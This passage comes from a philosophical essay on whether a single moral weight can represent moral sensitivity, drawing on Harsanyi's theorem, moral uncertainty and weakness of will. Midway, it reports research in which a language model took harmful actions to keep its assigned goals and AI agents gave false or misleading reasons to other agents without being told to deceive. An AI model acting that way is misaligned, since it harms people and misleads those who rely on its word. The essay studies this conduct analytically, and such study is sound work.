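They tried the test on simulated agents that gather fruit. A tall agent can reach and eat all the fruit. A short agent can eat only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30 per cent of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The tall agent can help by picking yellow fruit and dropping it for the short one. The researchers made helping a greater sacrifice by putting a desert between the yellow fruit and the red. The tall agent can't eat while it crosses, so the sacrifice grows with the desert's width.

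The tall agent's reward included a penalty for being ahead of the short one, weighted by β as in van Leeuwen and Alger's model. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts of width 0 to 15, then tested them on widths up to 20, including some they hadn't seen in training. As the desert widened, the agent with β at 0.75 helped most and the one at 0.5 helped less. The one at 0.25 stopped helping as soon as helping became harder.

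The researchers didn't run the morally neutral comparison, and they say they can't conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition without it. The results do show that the test can recover the order of three weights the designers had set.

Even with the neutral comparison, the test would measure a motive's strength, not whether it is moral. A volunteer who is desperately in love may work longer shifts than one who cares moderately about the charity, and he may weigh burdens normally in the rest of his life. Taking the date away would distinguish the two volunteers better than lengthening the shifts. The penalty in the simulation is also an uncertain measure of concern, because the tall agent could reduce it by eating less, which would not help the short one.

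### Goals against harms in a language model

Researchers can vary the stakes for language models by changing a few words in a prompt. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could preserve a goal only by causing harm, ranging from short delays to 100 deaths.

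They first measured the two sides separately. They asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe, for many pairs. From the answers they placed every goal on one scale and every harm on another. These scales agreed with the direction of the model's answers for 99 per cent of the pairs of goals and 98 per cent of the pairs of harms. Then they used the scales to predict what the model would choose when a goal and a harm conflicted:

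preference for the harmful option ≈ constant + a × goal importance − b × harm severity.

They measured this preference in log-odds, so 0 means an even chance, 2 means a probability of about 88 per cent and −2 about 12 per cent. The additive rule explained over half of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it, though a good part remains unexplained. This result is good evidence that a weighted sum captures something about the model's choices, especially since the scores come from separate questions, not the choices themselves. Studies of people often lack such independent scores.

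The model's choices also depended on how Jaipersaud and Creager presented the conflict. Adding a fictional story made the model refuse more often, but the conflicts stayed in roughly the same order from most to least likely to end in harm. A lower constant with unchanged a and b would produce this pattern, but a similar order doesn't show that a and b stayed the same. The model chose harm more often when it had to respond with a tool call (a command that a program carries out) than when it answered in free text. It did harm less often when it had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox.

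The last result is easy to misread, because a low rate of harm can have two causes:

rate of harm = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful.

A model that decides in every run and chooses harm in 10 per cent of them has a harm rate of 10 per cent. So does a model that decides in only a fifth of runs and chooses harm in half of those, but the second is far more dangerous once it understands the situation. In the mailbox and similar settings, the low harm rates came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision, and much less from refusals.

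### Honesty against confidentiality

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studies conflicts that involve more than one moral consideration. In a simulated company, AI agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Two of them, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of the two has to be paired with him. They have told only trusted colleagues about the harassment. Their agents learn about it from private messages, and another agent keeps asking these agents to explain their preferences. An agent can mislead the others, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give in and accept Bob.

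The main experiment used seven open-weight models from 2026, with 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. 135 of the agents tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive. Most runs still ended without a valid assignment because neither agent gave in.

Taraz and colleagues also varied the confidentiality instruction. With no instruction, 71 per cent of agents revealed the preference. This fell to 29 per cent with the ordinary instruction used in the main experiment, and to 1 per cent with a strong and specific one.

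A single moral weight can't resolve this conflict, just as it couldn't resolve the soldier's, because honesty and confidentiality are both moral considerations. Separate weights for honesty, confidentiality and the task would do better, but they might not stay fixed. The stricter instruction may have increased the weight on confidentiality, or it may have made revealing the secret a more serious breach while the weight stayed the same. Krupka and Weber faced a similar question about people and answered it by collecting separate ratings of each action. Asking each model how serious the breach would be under each instruction, as Jaipersaud and Creager did for harms, would help distinguish the two explanations.

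### Does a weight show that a machine has values?

The ethical weight in an embedding describes how the designer trained the agent. As Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out, the agent receives only the combined reward and can't prioritise its two parts separately. A 7.1-point penalty affects its learning in the same way whether it is for hitting someone or damaging a parcel. In Lorini's theory, by contrast, an agent's desires and moral values are separate attitudes. A trained agent may behave exactly as his formula predicts without having these two attitudes.

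A weight inferred from behaviour describes choices in the situations that the researchers tested. In one of Jaipersaud and Creager's settings, the option that the model favoured in a one-word answer predicted its later tool call almost perfectly, so the measured preference showed up in what the model did as well as what it said. But the same numbers would fit both a system that avoids harm because its training penalised certain kinds of answer and a system that believes harm is bad.

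None of these studies tests whether a machine has desires or moral values. On Lorini's definition, a desire involves attraction to something pleasant, and no reward function or table of choices establishes that a machine finds anything pleasant. Taraz and colleagues define deception by the false beliefs that an agent's statements systematically tend to produce. They leave intention out of the definition because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what led to its answer. In that written reasoning, agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim wasn't false. A person who did this would be making excuses, but a language model could instead be imitating how people write when they make excuses.

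## Can one number capture moral sensitivity?

The best argument for a single number comes from the aggregation theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 to support utilitarianism. He assumed that each member of a group ranks options rationally, that the group's own ranking is rational too, and that the group agrees with its members whenever they agree with each other. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The members don't have to be people, and Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the rankings can represent one individual's competing interests. We can therefore treat Ruth's desires and moral values as the members, and Ruth herself as the group.

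### Two motives in place of two people

The theorem concerns lotteries as well as certain options. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some chance of happening, as a coin toss does. A ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory if it meets four conditions:

- It compares any two lotteries.
- It contains no cycles.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
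- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never reverses their order. Economists call this condition independence.

Scores can represent such a ranking, and a lottery's value is then the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores.

Adapted from Greaves's statement of the theorem, the premises for Ruth are:

1. Her ranking by desires alone obeys expected utility theory.
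2. Her ranking by moral values alone obeys it.
3. Her overall ranking obeys it.
4. If her desires and her values both rank one lottery at least as high as another, so does her overall ranking. If one of them ranks it strictly higher, so does her overall ranking.

We can call the fourth premise *agreement*. The conclusion is that

overall utility = a × desirability + b × ideality + c,

where a and b are positive. The constant c never affects a choice, and dividing a and b by their sum gives the familiar formula with a moral weight of w = b/(a + b).

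Peitler and Schlag write in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024) that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but that later economists found several correct ones. We can follow the main idea of their proof by giving Ruth a fourth option, in which a friend who knows the owner offers to take the wallet and share any reward. This option scores 6 for both desirability and ideality.

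1. Leave the friend aside for a moment. Whatever overall utilities Ruth gives her three original options, some a, b and c will reproduce them, because there are three equations and three unknowns.
2. A coin toss between keeping the wallet and returning it has average scores of 5 and 5. So does a coin toss between the counter and the friend. Ruth's desires and her values are both indifferent between the two tosses, so by agreement she is indifferent overall.
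3. The utility of the friend must therefore equal the utility of keeping plus that of returning minus that of the counter. If those are 30, 70 and 40, the friend has a utility of 60.
4. The weighted sum satisfies the same equation, so the a, b and c that fit the first three options also fit the friend. A similar pair of lotteries settles the utility of any further option.
5. The second half of the agreement premise ensures that a and b are positive.

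The argument supports a fixed weight. As Pitis emphasises, the same weights apply in every situation the rankings cover. If Ruth's rankings cover both wallets and tax returns, her moral weight must be the same for both.

Applying the theorem to one person also avoids a problem that arises for groups. Pitis notes that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, and people often disagree about those. Ruth's desires and values both rely on her own beliefs, so the chance that the clerk will lose the wallet is the same for both, unless wishful thinking distorts it for one of them.

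The premises also do not have to hold exactly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relaxes agreement by letting the overall ranking go against the separate rankings, when they agree, by up to some amount ε. Overall utility then stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum. If Ruth never departs from agreement by more than 0.4 points, some weighted sum gives the overall utility of every option to within 0.2 points.

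### A coin toss against the counter

Many people would still leave the wallet at the counter as a reasonable compromise, even though no moral weight leads to that choice with Ruth's original scores. The theorem shows exactly what those people would have to reject.

A coin toss between keeping and returning averages 5 on both Ruth's desires and her values, while the counter scores 4 on both, so by agreement she prefers the toss overall. The utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, so at least one of them is as good as the toss, and therefore better than the counter. If Ruth prefers the counter to both, she violates a premise or the scores are wrong. Algebra gives the same result. Overall utilities of 1 for the counter and 0 for the other two options fit the formula only if a and b are both −0.5, which would mean that an option gets worse overall as it better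 satisfies her desires or her values.

She could reject expected utility theory for her overall ranking. For example, she might multiply her two scores instead of adding them, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. The counter then scores 16, and keeping and returning each score 0. But the coin toss scores 25, so she would rather toss a coin than simply keep or return the wallet. Suppose she tosses it and the result is to keep the wallet. Keeping scores 0, so she would now rather toss again. Peitler and Schlag use the independence condition to show that Nash's rule and another well-known bargaining rule both conflict with expected utility theory in this way.

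There is a respectable reason to accept this conflict in the case of groups. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if two people have equal claims to something they can't share, tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to one of them, although the toss is no better under expected utility theory. This reason doesn't carry over to Ruth, because her desire for the cash has no claim to a fair chance of winning.

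She could reject agreement instead. Perhaps she dislikes extremes, and wants neither to behave badly nor to be a saint. But her dislike of behaving badly ought to lower the ideality of keeping the wallet, and any embarrassment about saintliness ought to lower the desirability of returning it. With those changes, the counter might win without violating any premise. However, anyone can explain away any choice by adjusting the scores afterwards, so this reply is acceptable only if we can measure the scores without looking at the choice.

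Small departures from agreement aren't enough to put the counter first. If the weighted sum closest to Ruth's overall ranking weights both motives equally, the counter scores 4 and the other options each score 5. By Nascimento's result, each score can be off by at most ε/2, so the counter can come first only if ε is greater than 1.

### What do the scores measure?

Replacing each score with its square root preserves the order of the options on both scales. Keeping the wallet now has a desirability of about 3.16 and the counter 2, and the ideality scores change in the same way. With equal weights, the result is different:

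| Option | Utility with original scores | Utility with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 5 | 1.58 |
| Counter | 4 | 2 |
| Return | 5 | 1.58 |
| Coin toss between keep and return | 5 | 1.58 |

The counter wins for any moral weight between about 0.37 and 0.63. The objection from compromise is therefore an objection to one set of scores, and whether it succeeds depends on which set is right.

Expected utility theory offers a way to test whether the original scores or the square roots are right. We can ask Ruth to consider only what she would enjoy, and to compare catching her train without the cash with a gamble that gives her either both or neither. She will be indifferent when the gamble has a 40 per cent chance of giving her both if the original scores are right, and about a 63 per cent chance if the square roots are. We can test the scores for her values in a similar way, by asking what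 chance of returning the wallet, in a gamble between returning and stealing it, is morally as good as leaving it at the counter.

Some people will find the second question absurd. Someone who thinks stealing is simply forbidden may refuse any gamble that includes it, however good the odds. Her moral ranking then violates the second premise, and representing it requires something closer to lexical priority than a weight.

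Even if Ruth answers both questions, her answers may not measure how much she desires or values anything. Sen and the economist John Weymark raised this objection against Harsanyi. His theorem shows that overall good is a weighted sum of the scores that represent people's rankings of gambles, but not that those scores measure well-being. A person's well-being might instead be the square root of their score, or some other transformation of it.

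Greaves replies that the objection assumes a fact that may not exist. She imagines movers with cubic packages who ask whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until they decide whether "twice as big" means twice the side length, face area or volume, because ordinary talk of size settles only which cube is bigger. Similarly, before decision theory, talk of well-being settled which lives were better but not by precisely how much. Harsanyi could therefore stipulate that differences in well-being are the differences revealed by gambles, much as physicists made temperature more precise when they developed thermometers.

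If Greaves is right, we can make the same stipulation for Ruth. There may be no further fact about whether the counter is 40 or 63 per cent of the way from worst to best, and Ruth's attitude to gambles gives those words a definite meaning. Anyone who praises the counter as a compromise then has to say how they rank the gambles, and their answer may show that they never disagreed with the weighted sum.

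The reply is weaker for desires than for well-being. Lorini treats a desire as an attraction to something pleasant, and the strength of that attraction might have its own scale. Greaves considers a few ways to build such a scale for happiness, including counting the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness and measuring whatever in the brain produces it, though nobody knows whether either would work. If one did, a researcher could ask whether people combine the resulting numbers by adding them. Pitis explains that if people had to transform the numbers first, for instance by taking square roots, the original and transformed numbers couldn't both be expected-utility scores, because only changes of zero point and unit preserve the averages.

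It is also hard in practice to learn how Ruth ranks gambles by her desires alone, because her real choices to accept or refuse them reflect both her desires and her values. We have to ask her to imagine having no moral concerns, or find gambles that are morally neutral.

### A weight needs a stated scale

The theorem doesn't fix the units of the two scales, so the weighted sum's old problem of units remains. If we double all of Ruth's ideality scores, a weight of ½ has to become ⅓ for her to make the same choices. In general, multiplying the ideality scores by k turns w into

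w ÷ (w + k × (1 − w)).

Ruth may therefore have a moral weight of ½ and Tom one of ⅓, even though they would choose alike in every situation.

Peitler and Schlag fix the units by giving everyone's worst option a score of 0 and everyone's best option a score of 1. They want to treat people impartially, so they give everyone the same weight. Treating people impartially doesn't require giving motives equal weight, and a theory of moral sensitivity has to let the weights of motives differ. But we can still use the scale from 0 to 1 and leave the weight free.

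The result depends on which options count. One version of their rule uses only the options on offer, which brings back the problem of the second biscuit: it scores as high as a life-saving drug if each is the best thing available. The other uses every option that could arise in the setting. Peitler and Schlag illustrate the difference with five kindergarten children. Under one plan, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two plans count, the first wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, and the second plan wins.

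The wider scale is better for measuring a lasting trait, but researchers must decide what its extremes are. If the moral scale runs from genocide to sainthood, the difference between stealing a wallet and returning it is tiny, and even an honest person will need a weight close to 1. Researchers could choose more modest reference points, such as one theft on the moral scale and a month's pay on the other, and use them for everyone. They could then compare people, but the weight would measure how much money a person gives up to avoid a theft, which is useful but narrower than how moral the person is.

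### Desires on the supposition that a theory is true

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests a way to put moral considerations on the same scale as everything else an agent cares about when the agent is unsure which moral theory is true. Makins sees two obstacles to MacAskill's rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which weights each theory's scores by the agent's confidence in it. Theories may use different units, with no way to convert between them. They may also be about different things, such as welfare and rights, which would not be comparable even if the units could be converted.

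Makins therefore has the agent ask how much she would desire each option, all things considered, if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. The agent's answers are all on one psychological scale, so there are no units to convert. The method also works for a theory that contains only prohibitions, since she can imagine that lying is forbidden and ask herself how much she would then want to lie.

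Suppose Ruth is unsure whether she owes the owner anything. Her answers might be as follows.

| Option | Desire if she has a duty | Desire if she has none | Expected desire at 60% confidence in the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Counter | 4 | 1.2 | 2.88 |
| Return | 7 | 0 | 4.2 |

She returns the wallet if she is 60 per cent confident, but at 40 per cent, returning it would have an expected desire of only 2.8, so she would keep it.

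One objection comes from the philosopher Richard Bradley, who regards a supposition as the standpoint from which someone evaluates options. On this view, it makes no sense to compare options seen from different standpoints. Makins answers that people easily make such comparisons, for example when they find the beach more attractive supposing sun than supposing rain. This seems right, since it would otherwise be hard to explain how people make decisions under ordinary uncertainty.

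The proposal works well as a guide to choice and allows for people who are only moderately conscientious. MacAskill's rule assumes someone who cares only about doing right, whereas Makins treats conscientiousness as the degree to which a person compromises between morality and self-interest. But for the same reason, the proposal can't measure that degree. Subtracting the second column of Ruth's answers from the first gives the effect of the duty on her desires, which is 0, 2.8 and 7. These differences equal 0.7 times her ideality scores of 0, 4 and 10, but they also equal 0.35 times scores of 0, 8 and 20. They give only the product of the moral weight and the ideality scores, so neither can be worked out from her answers alone.

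The same problem affects extreme theories. Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who has 40 per cent confidence in a theory on which donating to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving to relatives scores 10. Her other theory slightly favours the relatives, but under MacAskill's rule the charity scores 424 overall and the relatives 40. On Makins's proposal, the winner need not be moved to donate as strongly as the first theory's scores suggest, even supposing that theory is true. If she isn't, we can't tell from her desires whether she thinks the theory exaggerates the stakes or cares less about morality when it is so demanding.

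### Separate weights for honesty, harm and fairness

Even with agreed scales, one weight may not be enough. Suppose a teacher has a free hour and can either correct a false statement she made in a report or re-mark the work of a pupil whom a colleague treated unfairly. The two tasks are equally tedious. She says the re-marking is morally better, and scores it 6 and the correction 4. Yet whenever she faces such a choice she corrects the report, because lies bother her more than unfairness does.

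No single moral weight fits her preferences. Her desires are tied and her values favour the re-marking, so by agreement she should prefer it. The obvious repair is to split her values into separate rankings for honesty, harm and fairness. Harsanyi's theorem works for any number of rankings, so it now implies a sum with four weights. If these are 0.4 for desire, 0.3 for honesty, 0.2 for harm and 0.1 for fairness, correcting the report adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for honesty and the re-marking adds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 for fairness.

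A defender of the single weight can attribute the difference to the person's ideality scores, as in the case of the passenger who never steals but rarely helps strangers. But if the defender always replies this way, a person's moral judgments become whatever her behaviour implies, and nobody could care too little about something she sincerely judges important.

Using four weights instead of one makes the theory harder to test. If the scales are fixed, one pair of options between which a person is indifferent determines a single weight, and a second pair tests it. Four weights that add up to 1 have three unknowns, so a researcher needs three such pairs to determine them and a fourth to test them. The researcher must also decide in advance which consideration belongs to which value. Keeping someone else's wallet, for example, is dishonest, harmful and unfair, so a researcher who categorises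 it after seeing the person's choice can fit almost any behaviour.

One number could still be a convenient summary if people who give more weight to honesty also tend to give more to harm and fairness. The experiments with two-player games give some reason to doubt that they do, since the two types of player that van Leeuwen and Alger identified had the same Kantian weight but very different attitudes to being ahead.

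### Options that are hard to compare

The theorem assumes that Ruth can compare any two options. The small-improvement argument challenges this assumption. A graduate has two offers, from a bank and from a hospice, and after much thought considers neither better. The bank then raises its salary by £100. The new offer is plainly better than the old one, but he still doesn't consider it better than the hospice's. As with Ann's two patients, he can't have been indifferent between the original offers, because then the extra £100 would have made him prefer the bank. So for him, neither of the original offers is better, and they aren't equally good.

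This can't happen with a single weight. Suppose the bank scores 8 for desirability and 2 for ideality, the hospice scores 2 and 8, and his weight is ½. Both jobs then have a utility of 5. If £100 adds 0.1 to the bank's desirability, the bank job's utility rises to 5.05 and he should take it at once.

The simplest reply is that he may have an exact weight but know only that it is near ½, and £100 is too little to remove his doubt. This explains the hesitation, and it implies that enough reflection or experience should end it. The reply becomes less believable if people hesitate just as much after years of thinking about the same choice.

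The alternative is to give him a range of weights, and to say that he prefers one option to another only if it scores at least as high at every weight in the range and higher at some. Across a range from 0.45 to 0.55, the bank's score goes from 5.3 to 4.7 and the hospice's from 4.7 to 5.3, so he prefers neither. The bank's desirability has to rise by more than 1.33 points, or about £1,330, before the bank scores higher at every weight in the range.

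Versions of Harsanyi's theorem exist for rankings that leave some options uncompared. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) still derives a sum of utilities for a finite group, but each utility can be an array of numbers rather than a single number. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) deals with groups whose members each have several utility functions.

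A range of weights also gives a new defence of choosing the counter. If Ruth's weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, keeping the wallet scores from 7 down to 3, returning it scores from 3 up to 7, and the counter always scores 4. Neither keeping nor returning the wallet beats the counter at every weight, so she could reasonably choose the counter. This defence fails if she is willing to toss a coin between the other two options, because the toss scores an average of 5 at every weight.

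A range has two parameters instead of one, and it makes no prediction when its ends imply different choices. A very wide range is compatible with nearly any choice. But researchers can still test the theory by measuring both ends. The pay rise that makes the graduate accept the bank job determines the upper end, and the improvement to the hospice that makes him accept the job there determines the lower end. Researchers can then predict how he will respond to a third offer.

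### Noticing a moral issue

In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four necessary components: moral sensitivity (noticing that a situation raises a moral issue), moral judgment (judging what would be right), moral motivation (giving that priority over other aims) and moral character (having the persistence to carry it out). What Lorini calls moral sensitivity is closest to Rest's moral *motivation*, so the shared term can mislead anyone comparing the two theories.

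In the weighted sum, Ruth's judgment appears in her ideality scores and her motivation in the weight. Noticing and persistence have no place. We could add noticing as a number n between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the moral side of the situation she takes in:

utility = (1 − w) × desirability + w × n × ideality.

Someone who gives moral considerations a weight of ⅔ but takes in only half of what matters morally adds ⅓ of the full moral score to ⅓ of the desire score. They therefore behave exactly like someone with a moral weight of ½ who takes in everything.

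A reminder can separate the two parameters, just as mentioning the owner separated the forgetful Tom from the indifferent one. Suppose half the passengers at a station return wallets. They might all notice the owner's loss, with only half caring enough to act on it. Or they might all have a weight of 0.7, with half never thinking about the owner. A sign reading "Someone is missing this" should change little in the first case, but in the second it should lead nearly everyone to return the wallet. Even if noticing is part of caring, a single measure of responsiveness covering both could predict how many people return wallets without the sign, but not the sign's effect.

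Measuring n directly is difficult because asking people whether they have thought about the owner makes them think about the owner. If they are asked afterwards, they may make excuses. A better design would show the reminder to a random half of the passengers and compare the two groups, although this measures noticing for the group and not for any one person. Noticing is also related to motivation. Some people in the experiments on moral wiggle room chose not to find out how their choice would affect someone else, and a person who cares a great deal about others will tend to look for ways in which she might be hurting them. If w and n rise together across people, the reminder will have its largest effect on those who care least to begin with, or none at all on people who don't care.

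### Strength of will

Rest's last component differs from both noticing and weighing, since a person can see the issue, rank the right act first and still fail to do it. Pitis gives an example that shows how this can happen while the weights stay fixed. An agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only a tenth. If the work is something the agent owes to other people, this is a conflict between a desire and a moral value. Adding the two kinds of value with equal weights gives these totals:

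| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the same table applies, so the agent plays again and ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves more generally that if motives can discount the future at different rates, no overall ranking can satisfy expected utility theory and agreement and stay consistent over time. The case for a fixed weight therefore assumes that Ruth's desires and values discount the future at the same rate. This seems unlikely, because temptations are often immediate and the good that people do for others often comes later.

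Pitis's solution lets the value of an action depend on what the agent has done before, which requires one extra parameter for each motive. In the example, Tuesday's play counts for half its value from Monday's point of view, and Tuesday's work for nine tenths. To stick to Monday's plan on Tuesday, the agent must give play only 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent, of the weight it had on Monday. This lowers the value of playing on Tuesday and then working from 3.20 to 2.98, slightly below the 3.00 from starting work at once.

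This suggests measuring strength of will by s, the share of that reduction the agent achieves. At s = 1 the agent keeps to Monday's plan, and at s = 0 it decides afresh each morning. In the example, it needs an s of at least 0.9 to start work on Tuesday. A person with a high moral weight and a low s would therefore make admirable plans but fail to carry them out.

The repair adds two discount rates and s to the moral weight, but a weak will looks just like a small weight if researchers observe only behaviour on the day. They would have to record people's plans as well as their actions. They could estimate the weight and the rates from choices made well in advance, and s from how often people keep to those choices. They could also offer a way to remove the temptation, such as a standing order that sends money to a charity on payday. A person who gives little has a reason to sign up if her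 will is weak, but not if she cares little.

This model still describes someone whose ranking changes when the temptation arrives. For Davidson's weak-willed agent, who makes two conflicting judgments at once, we would need one weight for judging and another for acting, say 0.7 and 0.4. With her original scores, Ruth would then keep the wallet while judging it best to return it. We could infer only the second weight from her actions, so evidence for the first would have to come from what she says or from the guilt she feels on the train.
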